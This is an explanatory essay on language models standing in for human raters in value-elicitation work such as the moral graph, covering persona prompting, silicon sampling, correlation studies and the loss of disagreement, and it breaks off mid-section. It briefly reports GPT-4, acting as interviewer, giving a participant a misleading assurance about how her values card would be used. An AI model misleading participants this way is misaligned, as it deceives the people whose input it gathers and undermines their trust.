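# Language models as simulated raters of moral wisdom, and their pull toward majority views

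## What does it mean to call one value wiser than another, and why ask a language model?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people would want. Before researchers can train a system to do this, they need a statement of what people want, which they call an alignment target. Some proposals build the target from people's judgments about values. Organisers describe a situation to a person, show them two values, and ask which is the wiser guide in that situation. With enough answers, they can estimate what a population considers wise, and developers can train a chatbot on the result.

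People answer slowly and expect payment, while a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same question in seconds. A *simulated rater* is a language model whose answer researchers use in place of a human participant's. It is an attractive substitute only if its answers relate to human ones in the right way, and the obvious worry is that it will repeat what most people say and that this will be taken for wisdom. Most of the evidence concerns opinion surveys and moral dilemmas, which are similar to votes on which value is wiser, but not the same.

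### Values cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation. It starts with three questions a user might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. A parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. Someone asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used. Each participant picks one question and tells a chatbot what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. The chatbot in the trial ran on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model.

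People tend to open with slogans or rules, so GPT-4 was instructed to interview them about what lies underneath, asking what they pay attention to when they choose this way, when they last lived by it, and whom they admire for it. GPT-4 then uses the answers to draft a *values card*, a short description of one value as the things a person attends to when choosing by it. Two people who both prize honesty would get separate cards if one attends to the weak points in the evidence for a claim and the other to a bodily sense of not meaning what he says. The cards leave out criteria that are merely practical. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend checks that it is open and that it allows an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy belongs on a card.

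A *context* is a short phrase for the moral aspect of a situation, such as "When advising someone in distress". The *moral graph* is a network of cards in which an arrow from one card to another records agreement that the second is wiser in a stated context. Nobody therefore has to decide whether curiosity is wiser than discipline in every context.

Here, a person considers value A wiser than value B in context C if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B in C. This can happen because A makes clear what was important about B all along, an idea from the philosopher Charles Taylor. It can also happen because A balances B against other things that matter, an idea from Ruth Chang, a philosopher who works on hard choices.

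One case from the trial illustrates the definition. A participant answered the abortion question by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. After a long interview, GPT-4 drafted a card titled "Religious Adherence". It instructs ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs, and it lists actions that fit those beliefs, feelings of loyalty and blessing, and the consequences of not adhering. In the finished graph, the card belongs to a branch about religion whose winning card, "Faith-anchored Personal Growth", directs ChatGPT's attention to the user's own relationship with her faith and to her conscience.

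Suppose two believers learn to choose by the second card. One valued religious teaching because following it was how she lived honestly before God. The second card states her concern more precisely, so she no longer needs the first card. The other believes that God's commands bind her whatever her conscience tells her. The second card omits that concern, so she still needs the first. Under the definition, the second card is wiser than the first for one believer but not for the other, even though the cards and the context are the same.

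The definition is deliberately limited to what it is for *a person to consider* one value wiser than another, because the stated aim is an account of moral learning that needs no ultimate standard. A researcher who has a model vote in a person's place can therefore compare its verdict with people's verdicts, or examine its reasons, but has no answer key to show whether it was right.

The published interview also shows how much a model can alter a participant's stated value before any vote takes place. The participant agreed that the card was accurate, but only if the user was a Christian, because she believed that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in a false religion would violate her own religion. GPT-4 assured her that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. This was misleading at best, since *OpenAI x DFT*, the October 2023 report on the trial by the authors'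 research group, the Meaning Alignment Institute, gives the goal as one model for people of every ideology and culture. She repeated her condition twice, but the card kept its general wording.

### How votes become arrows

The votes come after the interview, in a process that Klingefjord and colleagues run mostly by prompting GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 merges cards that express the same value, so that nobody votes on duplicates.
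2. A further prompt groups cards that could plausibly be wiser and less wise versions of each other.
3. For a pair of cards, GPT-4 works through a chain of questions: what both values were really about, what has become clear about the first one, and how the things on its list look from the second.
4. GPT-4 turns these answers into a short story about a person who used to live by the first value and now lives by the second.
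5. Each participant reads three such stories, picked by software for their closeness to her own card, with the two cards alongside. The question is whether the person in the story became wiser. She can answer yes, no or not sure.
6. If a majority agree that the second value is wiser, the authors draw an arrow.

One story from the trial describes a shift from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator used to push himself through routines and ended up exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led him to read for hours without needing discipline, and he concluded that curiosity takes a person further and more happily.

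The question participants answer differs from the definition, which concerns what a person would no longer need after learning to choose by a new value. Participants usually haven't learned to choose by the new value themselves, and instead judge a fictional stranger's account of having done so. The authors use stories because simply asking which value is wiser invites people to name the one they like. They want to distinguish gains in wisdom from shifts in focus, as when someone who cared about a child's curiosity starts to care about a healthy family life instead. Participants in the trial saw neither of those two values as an improvement on the other.

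But each story also argues for the move it describes, because the prompts are written to make that move look like a plausible gain. The paper lists GPT-4's bias among its limitations, along with the open question of how far a convincing story can sway people. It reports no test with the story reversed. In a reversed story, a girl might drift from craze to craze, finishing nothing, until a strict music teacher gives her the discipline that lets her play. Nobody knows whether participants who read that version would still have drawn the arrow from discipline to curiosity. Without that comparison, a "yes" mixes the participant's view of the values with the quality of GPT-4's storytelling.

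The 2023 trial used a sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. It produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. With three stories per person, there were at most 1,500 votes, or an average of at most fifteen per arrow, which is little evidence for the conclusions drawn from them.

The two accounts of the trial also differ on what counts as agreement. The paper gives the majority rule, while the earlier report by the Meaning Alignment Institute describes a stricter rule with four possible answers: an increase in wisdom, a decrease, an unrelated or parallel concern, or unsure. The organisers threw out an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers had high entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread across the options. With four options, entropy ranges from 0 bits when everybody agrees to 2 bits when the answers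 split equally. A vote of 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent has an entropy of about 1.5 bits, and a vote of 90, 4, 3 and 3 per cent about 0.6. Both votes have a clear majority, but the first would fail under a strict enough entropy limit. The organisers dropped only 2 of 71 candidate arrows for contention over direction.

### The fat middle and the forward edge

Klingefjord and colleagues firmly reject averaging people's values or taking the most popular ones. People live in different circumstances and learn from them, and either method would lose that learning. It would mean, they write, "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Yet an arrow enters their graph only with a majority, and the stricter rule requires something close to consensus.

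The two positions are compatible, but only if people can recognise wisdom that they do not yet have. Participants vote on a move from one value to another, with a reason in front of them, rather than for their favourite value. A card that a single person wrote can therefore beat a popular one if the others see the move as an improvement. PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages, then lets these votes build on one another. In the trial, a value common among women who had considered an abortion climbed the ranking this way.

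A *minority insight* is a judgment that few people hold and that others would have good reason to accept, for instance because it rests on relevant experience. The moral graph captures such an insight only when outsiders can see the point of it. Sometimes they surely can. At other times, what a few people know will not fit into a paragraph written by GPT-4 and read by fifteen strangers, and majority rule then excludes it, much as averaging would. *Our Tech*, a page about the Meaning Alignment Institute's methods, in effect concedes this limit when it describes the graph as a map of the values a community *thinks* are wisest.

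"What people think" can mean several things, as an invented example shows. A son asks a chatbot what to tell his dying father, and 100 people rank four values that could guide the reply: keep his hope up, tell him everything, follow the doctor's lead, or ask him how much he wants to know. Forty people put hope first. Thirty, who write most of the published advice on the subject, put telling him everything first. Twenty-five put following the doctor first, and everyone else puts it second. The last five, who have nursed dying relatives, put asking first, while the other 95 rank it last because they had never thought of it.

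| Kind of view | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | The answer given most often, whether or not more than half give it | Keep his hope up: 40 first choices |
| Majority view | What more than half support; among several options, the one that wins every head-to-head comparison | Follow the doctor: 60–40 against hope, 70–30 against telling everything, 95–5 against asking |
| Dominant-group view | What the group with the most influence holds, whatever its size | Tell him everything |
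| Wiser view | The value that would leave people with no further need of the others in this context | Ask him how much he wants to know |

Asking is wiser in the authors' sense because it balances the alternatives. It serves both a father who wants the facts and one who would rather not have them, and someone who has learned to ask needs no fixed rule for either. The example stipulates this, but a real vote has no column showing it. If the five carers tell the others what they saw and most of the hundred change their minds, the majority will hold the wiser view. The story-and-vote procedure tries to bring about this change. A rater who has absorbed only the first round of opinions would miss it and give one of the other three answers, depending on whether she followed the most common reply, the best compromise or the published advice.

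The modal answer can fall short of a majority even when there are only three options. Suppose that in a single wisdom vote 45 people answer yes, 35 no and 20 not sure. Yes is the modal answer, but fewer than half of the voters gave it, so if the unsure count as voters there should be no arrow. A hundred copies of a model that always gave the modal answer would all answer yes, making the arrow unanimous.

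### Three jobs for a model

A language model can write the stories, give its own judgments, or simulate a participant. Doing one of these well is weak evidence that it can do another well.

In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 wrote the stories and people voted. A model in this role affects the result both by persuading voters and by choosing which pairs of values they see. An experimenter could measure the stories' effect by keeping the two values fixed, varying the story, and checking whether the votes change.

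An *own-voice judgment* is one that the model gives as itself, without being told to answer as a particular person. Someone shows it two values and a context and asks which value is wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues hope for something similar on a much larger scale, with a superintelligent system adding new values and arrows to the graph. People could check these additions, or weaker models could, if people in turn checked those models. Agreement with the public doesn't matter for this purpose, because a model that only repeated what most people already think would add nothing to the graph that a poll couldn't.

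The simulated rater, a model that stands in for a participant, serves nearly the opposite purpose. In persona prompting, a researcher describes a person to the model and asks it to answer as that person would. The model does well if it gives the answer the person would have given, even when that answer is wrong or in the minority, so an answer wiser than the person's own would be inaccurate.

In practice, a model can easily go from judge to stand-in for human participants, because its own judgment becomes a simulated vote as soon as somebody adds it to the tally. The reason to give that judgment weight then changes, even though the number is the same. A human participant's vote counts partly because she will live with the resulting chatbot. The model's vote can have that kind of authority only if it tracks what she and others like her would say.

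### Why use models at all

The most obvious reason to ask a language model is that asking people is expensive. The median participant in the trial needed 15 minutes, so 500 people spent about 125 hours in total on a graph that covers three questions in one country. The Meaning Alignment Institute estimated that the participants and computing for a worldwide run on 100 questions would cost $50,000.

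The number of possible comparisons also grows faster than the number of values. 85 cards make 3,570 possible pairs. At fifteen votes a pair and three votes a person, comparing them all would take 17,850 participants for a single context. GPT-4's grouping step avoids this by discarding most pairs in advance, which saves a lot of money but also means that a model's output determines which comparisons people never make. A simulated rater could compare every pair, and do so again whenever someone submits a new card.

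Another reason to ask a language model is speed. In July 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* described AI representatives that would act on a structured understanding of their constituents' values and negotiate for them in real time, whereas institutions now rely on slow and shallow polls. Such a representative would stand in for people as a simulated rater does, but with more power. Errors about a small group would be harder to notice, since the group would learn of them only after its representative had negotiated.

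### What the Institute built

The Meaning Alignment Institute itself took some steps toward automating such judgments. An undated page from the Institute describes software with a command called "wise-ai battle", which compares two ways of responding to a moral situation and automatically judges which is wiser. The model gives its own judgment rather than simulating a human rater's, and it compares responses, whereas the trial compared values. The page adds that GPT-4 understood morally significant situations well but generally failed to respond to them appropriately, and that the Institute's own prompt chain made for a "significantly wiser chatbot". It gives no figures for either claim and no comparison with human judges. Both claims concern a model that is now several generations old.

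The Meaning Alignment Institute's project list, also undated, includes the more ambitious plan, a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for training a wise open-source model. The project is marked as funded and in progress, but the one-line entry leaves unclear whether models would cast the wisdom votes or only write the cards. The list also has a project, marked as unfunded, on whether weaker AI systems can evaluate the moral reasoning of stronger ones.

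Klingefjord asked for money on the funding site Manifund, in a proposal titled *Wise AI*, to generate synthetic data from the group's theory of moral learning and train a model on it. He promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months. His two-sentence final report on the grant mentions funding from other sources and refers readers to the group's newsletter.

A model and datasets appeared in 2024. The Meaning Alignment Institute's model card, *WiseLLama-8B*, describes a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model trained on synthetic conversations about harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. For each question, a chain of prompts led another model to reason about the user's situation, identify what deserved attention, and base its response on that. The card doesn't mention comparing two values or voting on which was wiser, and it notes that no paper accompanies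 the model. WiseLLama-8B was therefore trained on another model's output about what matters, which is different from building a moral graph with simulated voters.

There is no public trace of the synthetic graph where one would expect it. The Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter archive lists posts up to February 2026, and none announces a finished graph, though an unannounced one may exist, perhaps in a code repository. The group seems to have moved on to other work. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* for structured representations of value across institutions as well as AI systems, and they count values cards among the examples. Their table lists the approach's problems as "still mostly theoretical" and "few existing implementations". The institute's February 2026 post, *Model Integrity and Character*, discusses how a model might have a stable character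 and calls for a better grammar for expressing and revising its values, but it reports no human or simulated votes.

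## How is a model made to answer as a human rater, and how well does it match the average?

In the moral graph trial, each participant read a story about someone who had moved from one value to another and said whether that person had become wiser. To use a language model in place of the participant, a researcher has to turn its output into a yes, a no or a not sure, and the choice of method can change the tally a lot. Suppose 100 people read the story in which a man gives up his exhausting routines and lets curiosity guide him, and 60 answer yes, 25 no and 15 not sure. These numbers are hypothetical, as are all the model votes on this story that follow.

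### Five ways to get a vote

The simplest method is to paste the story into a prompt, ask the question and take the reply, which is an own-voice judgment. If the model answers yes, it matches the most common human answer, but the reply doesn't show that 40 people answered differently. On a contested question, the model may not give the most common answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a version of the trolley problem with three options: push a man to his death to save others, flip a switch that sacrifices someone less directly, or do nothing. In an earlier experiment, 27 per cent of students chose to push the man, 34 per cent chose the switch and 39 per cent chose to do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude both chose the switch.

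Persona prompting puts a description of a person before the question. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) wrote prompts from 14 facts about each of 2,012 people who had answered a survey in Singapore, including age, religion, ethnicity, home language, schooling and job. Each description ended with an instruction to answer according to the persona. For the curiosity story, a researcher might describe a 58-year-old violin teacher with two children, and the model might answer no. A hundred personas might produce 85 yes votes, 10 no and 5 not sure.

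The description can include more than demographics. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) simulated the heads of drug companies from biographical facts, the executives' own speeches and interviews, or scores for five moral concerns that software had extracted from those texts. The simulated executives then filled in a moral questionnaire. Personas given the scores matched those scores most closely, with correlations of about 0.6 or more on four of the five concerns, while personas given only the texts showed little consistent match. Since the scores were already in the prompt, this mostly shows that a model can follow a description of someone's morals but has more trouble working one out from what the person said.

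Repeated sampling works because a language model picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often the less likely ones appear. A model asked about the story 100 times might answer yes 92 times, no 3 times and not sure 5 times. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* used 240 queries to each model in place of 240 experimental subjects.

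But these repeats all come from one prompt, so their spread reflects the randomness of the model's output, not necessarily how much people disagree. Sometimes the answers hardly vary. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, couldn't analyse six of the 14 studies they tried to replicate, because GPT-3.5 kept giving the same supposedly correct answer.

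Repeating a prompt is more useful as a check on reliability. Garzon-Vico and colleagues gave 181 virtual executives dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and ran each prompt five times. In one of the two prompt conditions, executives with a stronger concern about harm were more willing to sacrifice someone in one run, but were less willing or showed no difference in the others. A researcher who ran the prompt only once could have reported any of these results.

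Some systems let the researcher read the *answer probabilities*. Instead of asking the same question 100 times, she can add the probability that the next word is "yes" to the probabilities of variants such as "Yes", and get a total of, say, 0.92. At a temperature of 1, the share of yes answers would approach this total if she kept repeating the question. If she has 100 personas, each with a 0.6 probability of answering yes, averaging the probabilities gives 60 per cent, the same as the people, but recording each persona's most likely answer gives 100 yes votes and a unanimous arrow.

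Finally, she can ask the model to *state the whole distribution* by estimating how many out of 100 American adults would answer yes, no and not sure. The model might reply 65, 20 and 15. Of the five methods, only this one can express disagreement in a single reply. The reply is a forecast of other people's votes, so it depends on what the model has absorbed about that population. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western ones.

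A model can also produce a distribution of ratings indirectly. Each persona comments in its own words, and software measures how close the comment is in meaning to a reference statement for each point on the scale. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test of this technique by the consultancy PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive, on 57 surveys about personal-care products. The technique reproduced people's ranking of the products by intention to buy at about 90 per cent of the reliability that people achieve when they answer twice. Rating personal-care products is very different from rating wisdom, though, and nobody seems to have tried the technique on values cards.

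These methods leave the researcher many choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: which model to use, what temperature to set, how much demographic detail to include, and how to ask for a rating. If someone tries many combinations and publishes the one that best fits a human survey, the published fit will overstate how well the method works on a new question without a human survey.

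### Where silicon samples come from

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling, using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They started from an obvious objection. The people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of voters, so a model trained on their text will give a skewed picture of how a country votes. They answered it with a formula for the share of people who vote a certain way, V, given their backgrounds, B:

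P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

The sum runs over all backgrounds. P(V | B) is the chance that someone with background B votes this way, and P(B) is how common that background is. Argyle and colleagues took P(V | B) from GPT-3 and P(B) from a representative survey.

Suppose that in a wisdom vote, a model answers yes to the curiosity story 90 per cent of the time for personas under 40 and 50 per cent of the time for older ones. If four-fifths of its training text came from people under 40, weighting the groups by their share of the text would give 82 per cent yes. For a population with equal numbers of each, the weighted average should be 70 per cent. Changing the weights gives the right result only if the figures for each group are accurate. If older people would really answer yes only 20 per cent of the time, new weights won't correct that error.

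The method needs what Argyle and colleagues called *algorithmic fidelity*, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human groups. They set out four criteria for it: the model's answers should be indistinguishable from human ones, allow a reader to infer the persona's background, follow naturally from the prompt, and show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical threshold for meeting these criteria, and they did not claim to simulate any particular individual.

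In the first test, GPT-3 received first-person descriptions based on real survey participants and, for each one, listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Almost 2,900 people then judged a mixture of these lists and human ones. They thought a human had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly 60.1 per cent of the time from human lists and 52.8 per cent of the time from GPT-3's, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

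In the best-known test, researchers gave GPT-3 up to ten facts about each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and measured the probability that it would complete a sentence about voting with the Republican presidential candidate's name. The average probability was 39.1 per cent for 2012, compared with 40.4 per cent in the survey. For 2016 it was 43.2 per cent, compared with 47.7, and for 2020 it was 47.2 per cent, compared with 41.2. The 2020 election took place after GPT-3's training text ended. To compare individuals, the researchers rounded each probability to a definite vote. The correlation between simulated and real votes was between 0.90 and 0.94 in all three years.

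The prompt included party identification and political ideology, which make a voter easy to predict. Simulated and real votes agreed 97 per cent of the time among strong partisans, but only 53 per cent of the time among pure independents in 2020, which is little better than chance, and the correlation for that group was 0.02. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. But someone judging whether curiosity is wiser than discipline has no equivalent of a party label, so the results for independents may be a better guide to how well a model can simulate wisdom votes than the results for partisans.

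### How close the averages come

Research on models as moral raters grew quickly after this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They object that these evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios.

The most influential result of this kind comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, a 2023 paper by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues. They took moral scenarios from five published papers, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space, or saving someone from being hit by a car. They showed text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, sixteen scenarios with human ratings as examples, then had it rate 464 others from very immoral to very moral. The correlation between its ratings and the average human ratings was 0.95, where 0 means no linear relationship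 and 1 means a perfect positive one. In the dataset that recorded age and gender, the correlation was above 0.93 for every group.

The scenarios had already been published, so the model might have memorised them. *How are those AI participants doing anyway* reports that Dillion and colleagues checked this by giving the model the beginning of a scenario and comparing its continuation with the real one. The continuations differed, which is evidence against word-for-word memorisation, but the training text may still have contained many similar sentences together with people's reactions to them.

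Dillion and colleagues described their result more cautiously than many who cite it, calling it an anecdote. They suggested that moral judgments may be easy to predict because they depend on visible features, such as an intentional act and a vulnerable victim. They also listed failures. Unlike people, GPT-3.5 didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged the killing of enemies in war more harshly than people did. They warned that any one model can act as only a single participant. In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), the philosophers Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues replied that human subjects are in various ways indispensable.

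The model's average ratings also come close to the human averages when it imitates particular people answering philosophical questions. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", on a scale from 0 to 100. The statements concern scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. GPT-3.5-turbo answered the questionnaire once for each participant. For physicists, the prompt gave their field, their years in research, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied. For philosophers, it gave their declared position on scientific realism.

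Averaged over the 30 statements, the personas' mean answers differed from those of the people by 8.4 percentage points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The gap was under 10 points on 21 statements for physicists and 19 for philosophers. It was 0.3 points on whether electrons exist, but reached 24.6 on the claim that general relativity is only a tool for prediction and does not reveal an order in nature. The survey appeared after GPT-3.5-turbo's release, so the model could not have memorised the results.

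Whether an average gap of 8 points is small depends on how much people's views differ in the first place. Physicists were 4.3 points more realist than philosophers on the study's overall score. The personas differed in the same direction, but only by about half as much, 2.3 points. People's answers also varied far more than the personas' did, with standard deviations 12 to 15 points higher. The study shows that personas can land near the average on a question without a settled answer. This is useful to know when considering wisdom votes, but the study doesn't test them, since none of its statements is about morals.

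*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* comes a little closer to comparing values. People used an 11-point scale to rate careful thought and gut feeling as ways of making decisions. GPT-3.5's average ratings differed from theirs by 0.62 points, and GPT-4's by 0.44. The paper's explanation is that a preference for careful thought is common in the text the models learned from.

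All these models are now old. The best recent check on moral averages is by Lam and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4, from March 2026. They had it answer as Singaporean personas, running each one 30 times, and rate how justifiable 19 things are, including theft, divorce and euthanasia, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). On these questions the simulated means differed from the real ones by about 0.3 of a standard deviation, which the researchers call moderately faithful. The gap was larger on questions about immigration, at 0.5 to 0.6.

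When GPT-5.4 answered a few questions at a time, the personas' moral judgments were too strict on acts that most people condemn and too tolerant of acts that divide people. Benefits fraud had a mean of 1.00, against 2.51 in the survey, while divorce had 6.02 against 4.14 and homosexuality had 5.05 against 3.38. The mean for euthanasia was close, at 4.34 against 4.06. A simulated answer exactly matched that of the real person behind the persona only about 40 per cent of the time.

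### What happens when a few words change

High correlations on published scenarios don't show whether a model responds to a scenario's meaning or to its resemblance to familiar text. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed but the sentence looked much the same. They randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the old or the new versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions, ten times each: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b, and Centaur, a version of Llama with extra training on human answers from psychology experiments. The instructions told both people and models that odd wording was not an error.

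| Change in wording | People's mean, before → after | GPT-4o-mini's mean, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Took a shortcut on → ran on the marathon course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
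| Copied a classmate's answer sheet → notes | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |
| Helped a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

Each model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.97 to 0.99 for the original sentences, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones. People's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points between the two versions, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. The average human rating changed sign on eight of the 30 items, while GPT-4o-mini's changed sign on none. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded sentences correlated at 0.99 with its ratings of the originals.

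The original items also made a high correlation very easy to get. People's average ratings were between 2.4 and 3.4 for the 16 good acts and between −3.5 and −1.9 for the 14 bad ones. A rater who gave +4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would correlate with those averages at 0.99, matching the best model. A near-perfect correlation on these 30 sentences therefore shows only that a model can tell good acts from bad ones. The full set of 464 covers more kinds of act, so its correlation of 0.95 may be somewhat stronger evidence of agreement, but it could also come largely from separating good acts from bad.

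The fall in correlation to around 0.5 should also be interpreted with care. Many of the new sentences describe neutral or absurd acts, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people's average ratings for them lie closer together, which alone makes a high correlation harder to reach. People also gave a positive rating to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, which suggests that some of them missed the change in wording too. GPT-4o-mini did respond to some changes, and its rating moved further than people's did when the answer sheet became notes.

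Schröder and colleagues argue that because a language model learns from strings of text, researchers can expect it to extend its behaviour to similar strings but not to similar meanings. Their evidence is narrower than this claim. Llama and Centaur responded to the rewording more than twice as strongly as GPT-4o-mini, so the fault varies from model to model. None of the four models is current, and no one appears to have published a rerun on a 2026 model. A recent system would very probably notice the difference between shaving an elder and shaming him, but GPT-5.4's errors on divorce and benefits fraud are a reason not to assume that it would then give the rating that people give.

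Even so, the experiment changes how to read the earlier correlations. They show that models reproduced average judgments of familiar kinds of act, but wisdom votes are rarely about such acts. GPT-4 wrote new stories for the trial, and the two cards in a comparison often cover the same topic and differ in a few phrases. "Religious Adherence" and "Faith-anchored Personal Growth" are both about a believer's relation to her religion, and the choice between them depends on whether the card mentions her conscience. A rater that responds mainly to the general topic would treat them as the same card.

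Schröder and colleagues also repeat an argument from earlier critics. Even if a model nearly always matched people, a researcher with a new question would need human answers to check that it matched this time, and could then just use those answers. This is too strong if a small human sample can check a large simulated one. But somebody still has to collect real wisdom votes before anyone can trust simulated ones, and the 0.95 from 2023 can't replace those votes.

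### What a correlation of averages leaves out

A model could pass every test of this kind and still have removed all disagreement, because a correlation between item averages doesn't use the individual answers. In this made-up example, four people rate five items from 0 to 6, and a model answers as four personas based on them.

| Item | Four people's answers | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's answers for the four personas | Model's mean | Model's standard deviation |
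|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 4, 4 | 2 | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 6, 6 | 3 | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 4 | 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 5 | 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns of means is exactly 1, and the average error is 0, but none of the model's answers matches any person's answer to the same item. On item C, the people's answers are split between the two ends of the scale, while all four personas' answers are in the middle, which no person chose. If these were judgments of whether a value is wise, the model's answers would show a mild consensus on a question that bitterly divided the people.

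A correlation can also be high when the model gets the averages wrong. It would still be 1 if the model's answers were all a point too high, or all twice as far from the middle of the scale as the human averages. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises an experiment with a similar result. Matthew Grizzard's team compared text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 situations. The ratings correlated highly, but the models and the people differed clearly on 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values.

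In other cases, even a good model can't be expected to correlate with the human average at close to 1, because that average varies from one sample of people to another. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, two random halves of the human sample correlated with each other at only 0.60, so the best models' correlations of 0.41 to 0.43 should be compared with 0.60 rather than 1.

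The Singapore survey's results are close to those in the made-up table. With a few questions per prompt, the simulated and real averages for the 19 ethical items correlate at about 0.94, close to the well-known figure for GPT-3.5. But on seven of the 19 items, the simulated mean was 1.00, the lowest possible score. For benefits fraud, the real answers had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, but fewer than one in 200 of the roughly 60,000 simulated answers can have been anything other than "never justifiable".

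## Do simulated raters keep the disagreement found among people?

*Dispersion* is how widely a set of answers spreads, and *homogenization* is the loss of dispersion when model answers replace human ones. The simulated verdicts on benefits fraud are an extreme case of homogenization. Homogenization would do more harm to a moral graph than to a poll that reports only averages. The organisers of the 2023 trial used disagreement to decide which arrows to throw out, so simulated raters that agreed too readily would keep arrows that people would have contested.

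### Measuring spread

Suppose 100 people vote yes or no on the curiosity story, with no "unsure" option, and 60 vote yes and 40 vote no. Of 100 simulated raters, 92 vote yes and 8 vote no. If p is the share of yes votes, the variance is p(1 − p), and the standard deviation is its square root. The trial's organisers used entropy, which is at most 1 bit when there are two options.

| Measure | People (60–40) | Simulated raters (92–8) | Share of human dispersion kept |
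|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.24 | 0.07 | 31% |
| Standard deviation | 0.49 | 0.27 | 55% |
| Entropy | 0.97 bits | 0.40 bits | 41% |

For the same votes, the simulated raters' variance is 69 per cent lower than the people's, but their standard deviation is only 45 per cent lower. Anyone comparing studies that use different measures has to convert the results to the same measure first. On a scale with many points, standard deviation also depends on how far apart the answers are, while entropy depends only on how they are divided among the points. Half the answers at 1 and half at 10 give the same entropy as half at 5 and half at 6, but a standard deviation nine times as large.

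None of these measures shows which side most raters take. If the simulated raters had voted 40 yes and 60 no, all three would match the human figures exactly, even though the majority had switched from yes to no. The difference between the human and simulated shares of yes answers does reflect the switch. It is 0.20 for the reversed vote and 0.32 for the 92–8 vote.

### When people split evenly

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) used this difference to compare models with people on everyday moral dilemmas. The dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone refused to pay for a brother's graduate school. Commenters reply with a verdict and a reason.

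The researchers collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024 and filtered them down to 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 each. For every human verdict on a dilemma, they asked a model for one of its own, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", with a short reason. The gap for dilemma *i* is:

Δᵢ = | share of people answering "acceptable" − share of model answers that are "acceptable" |

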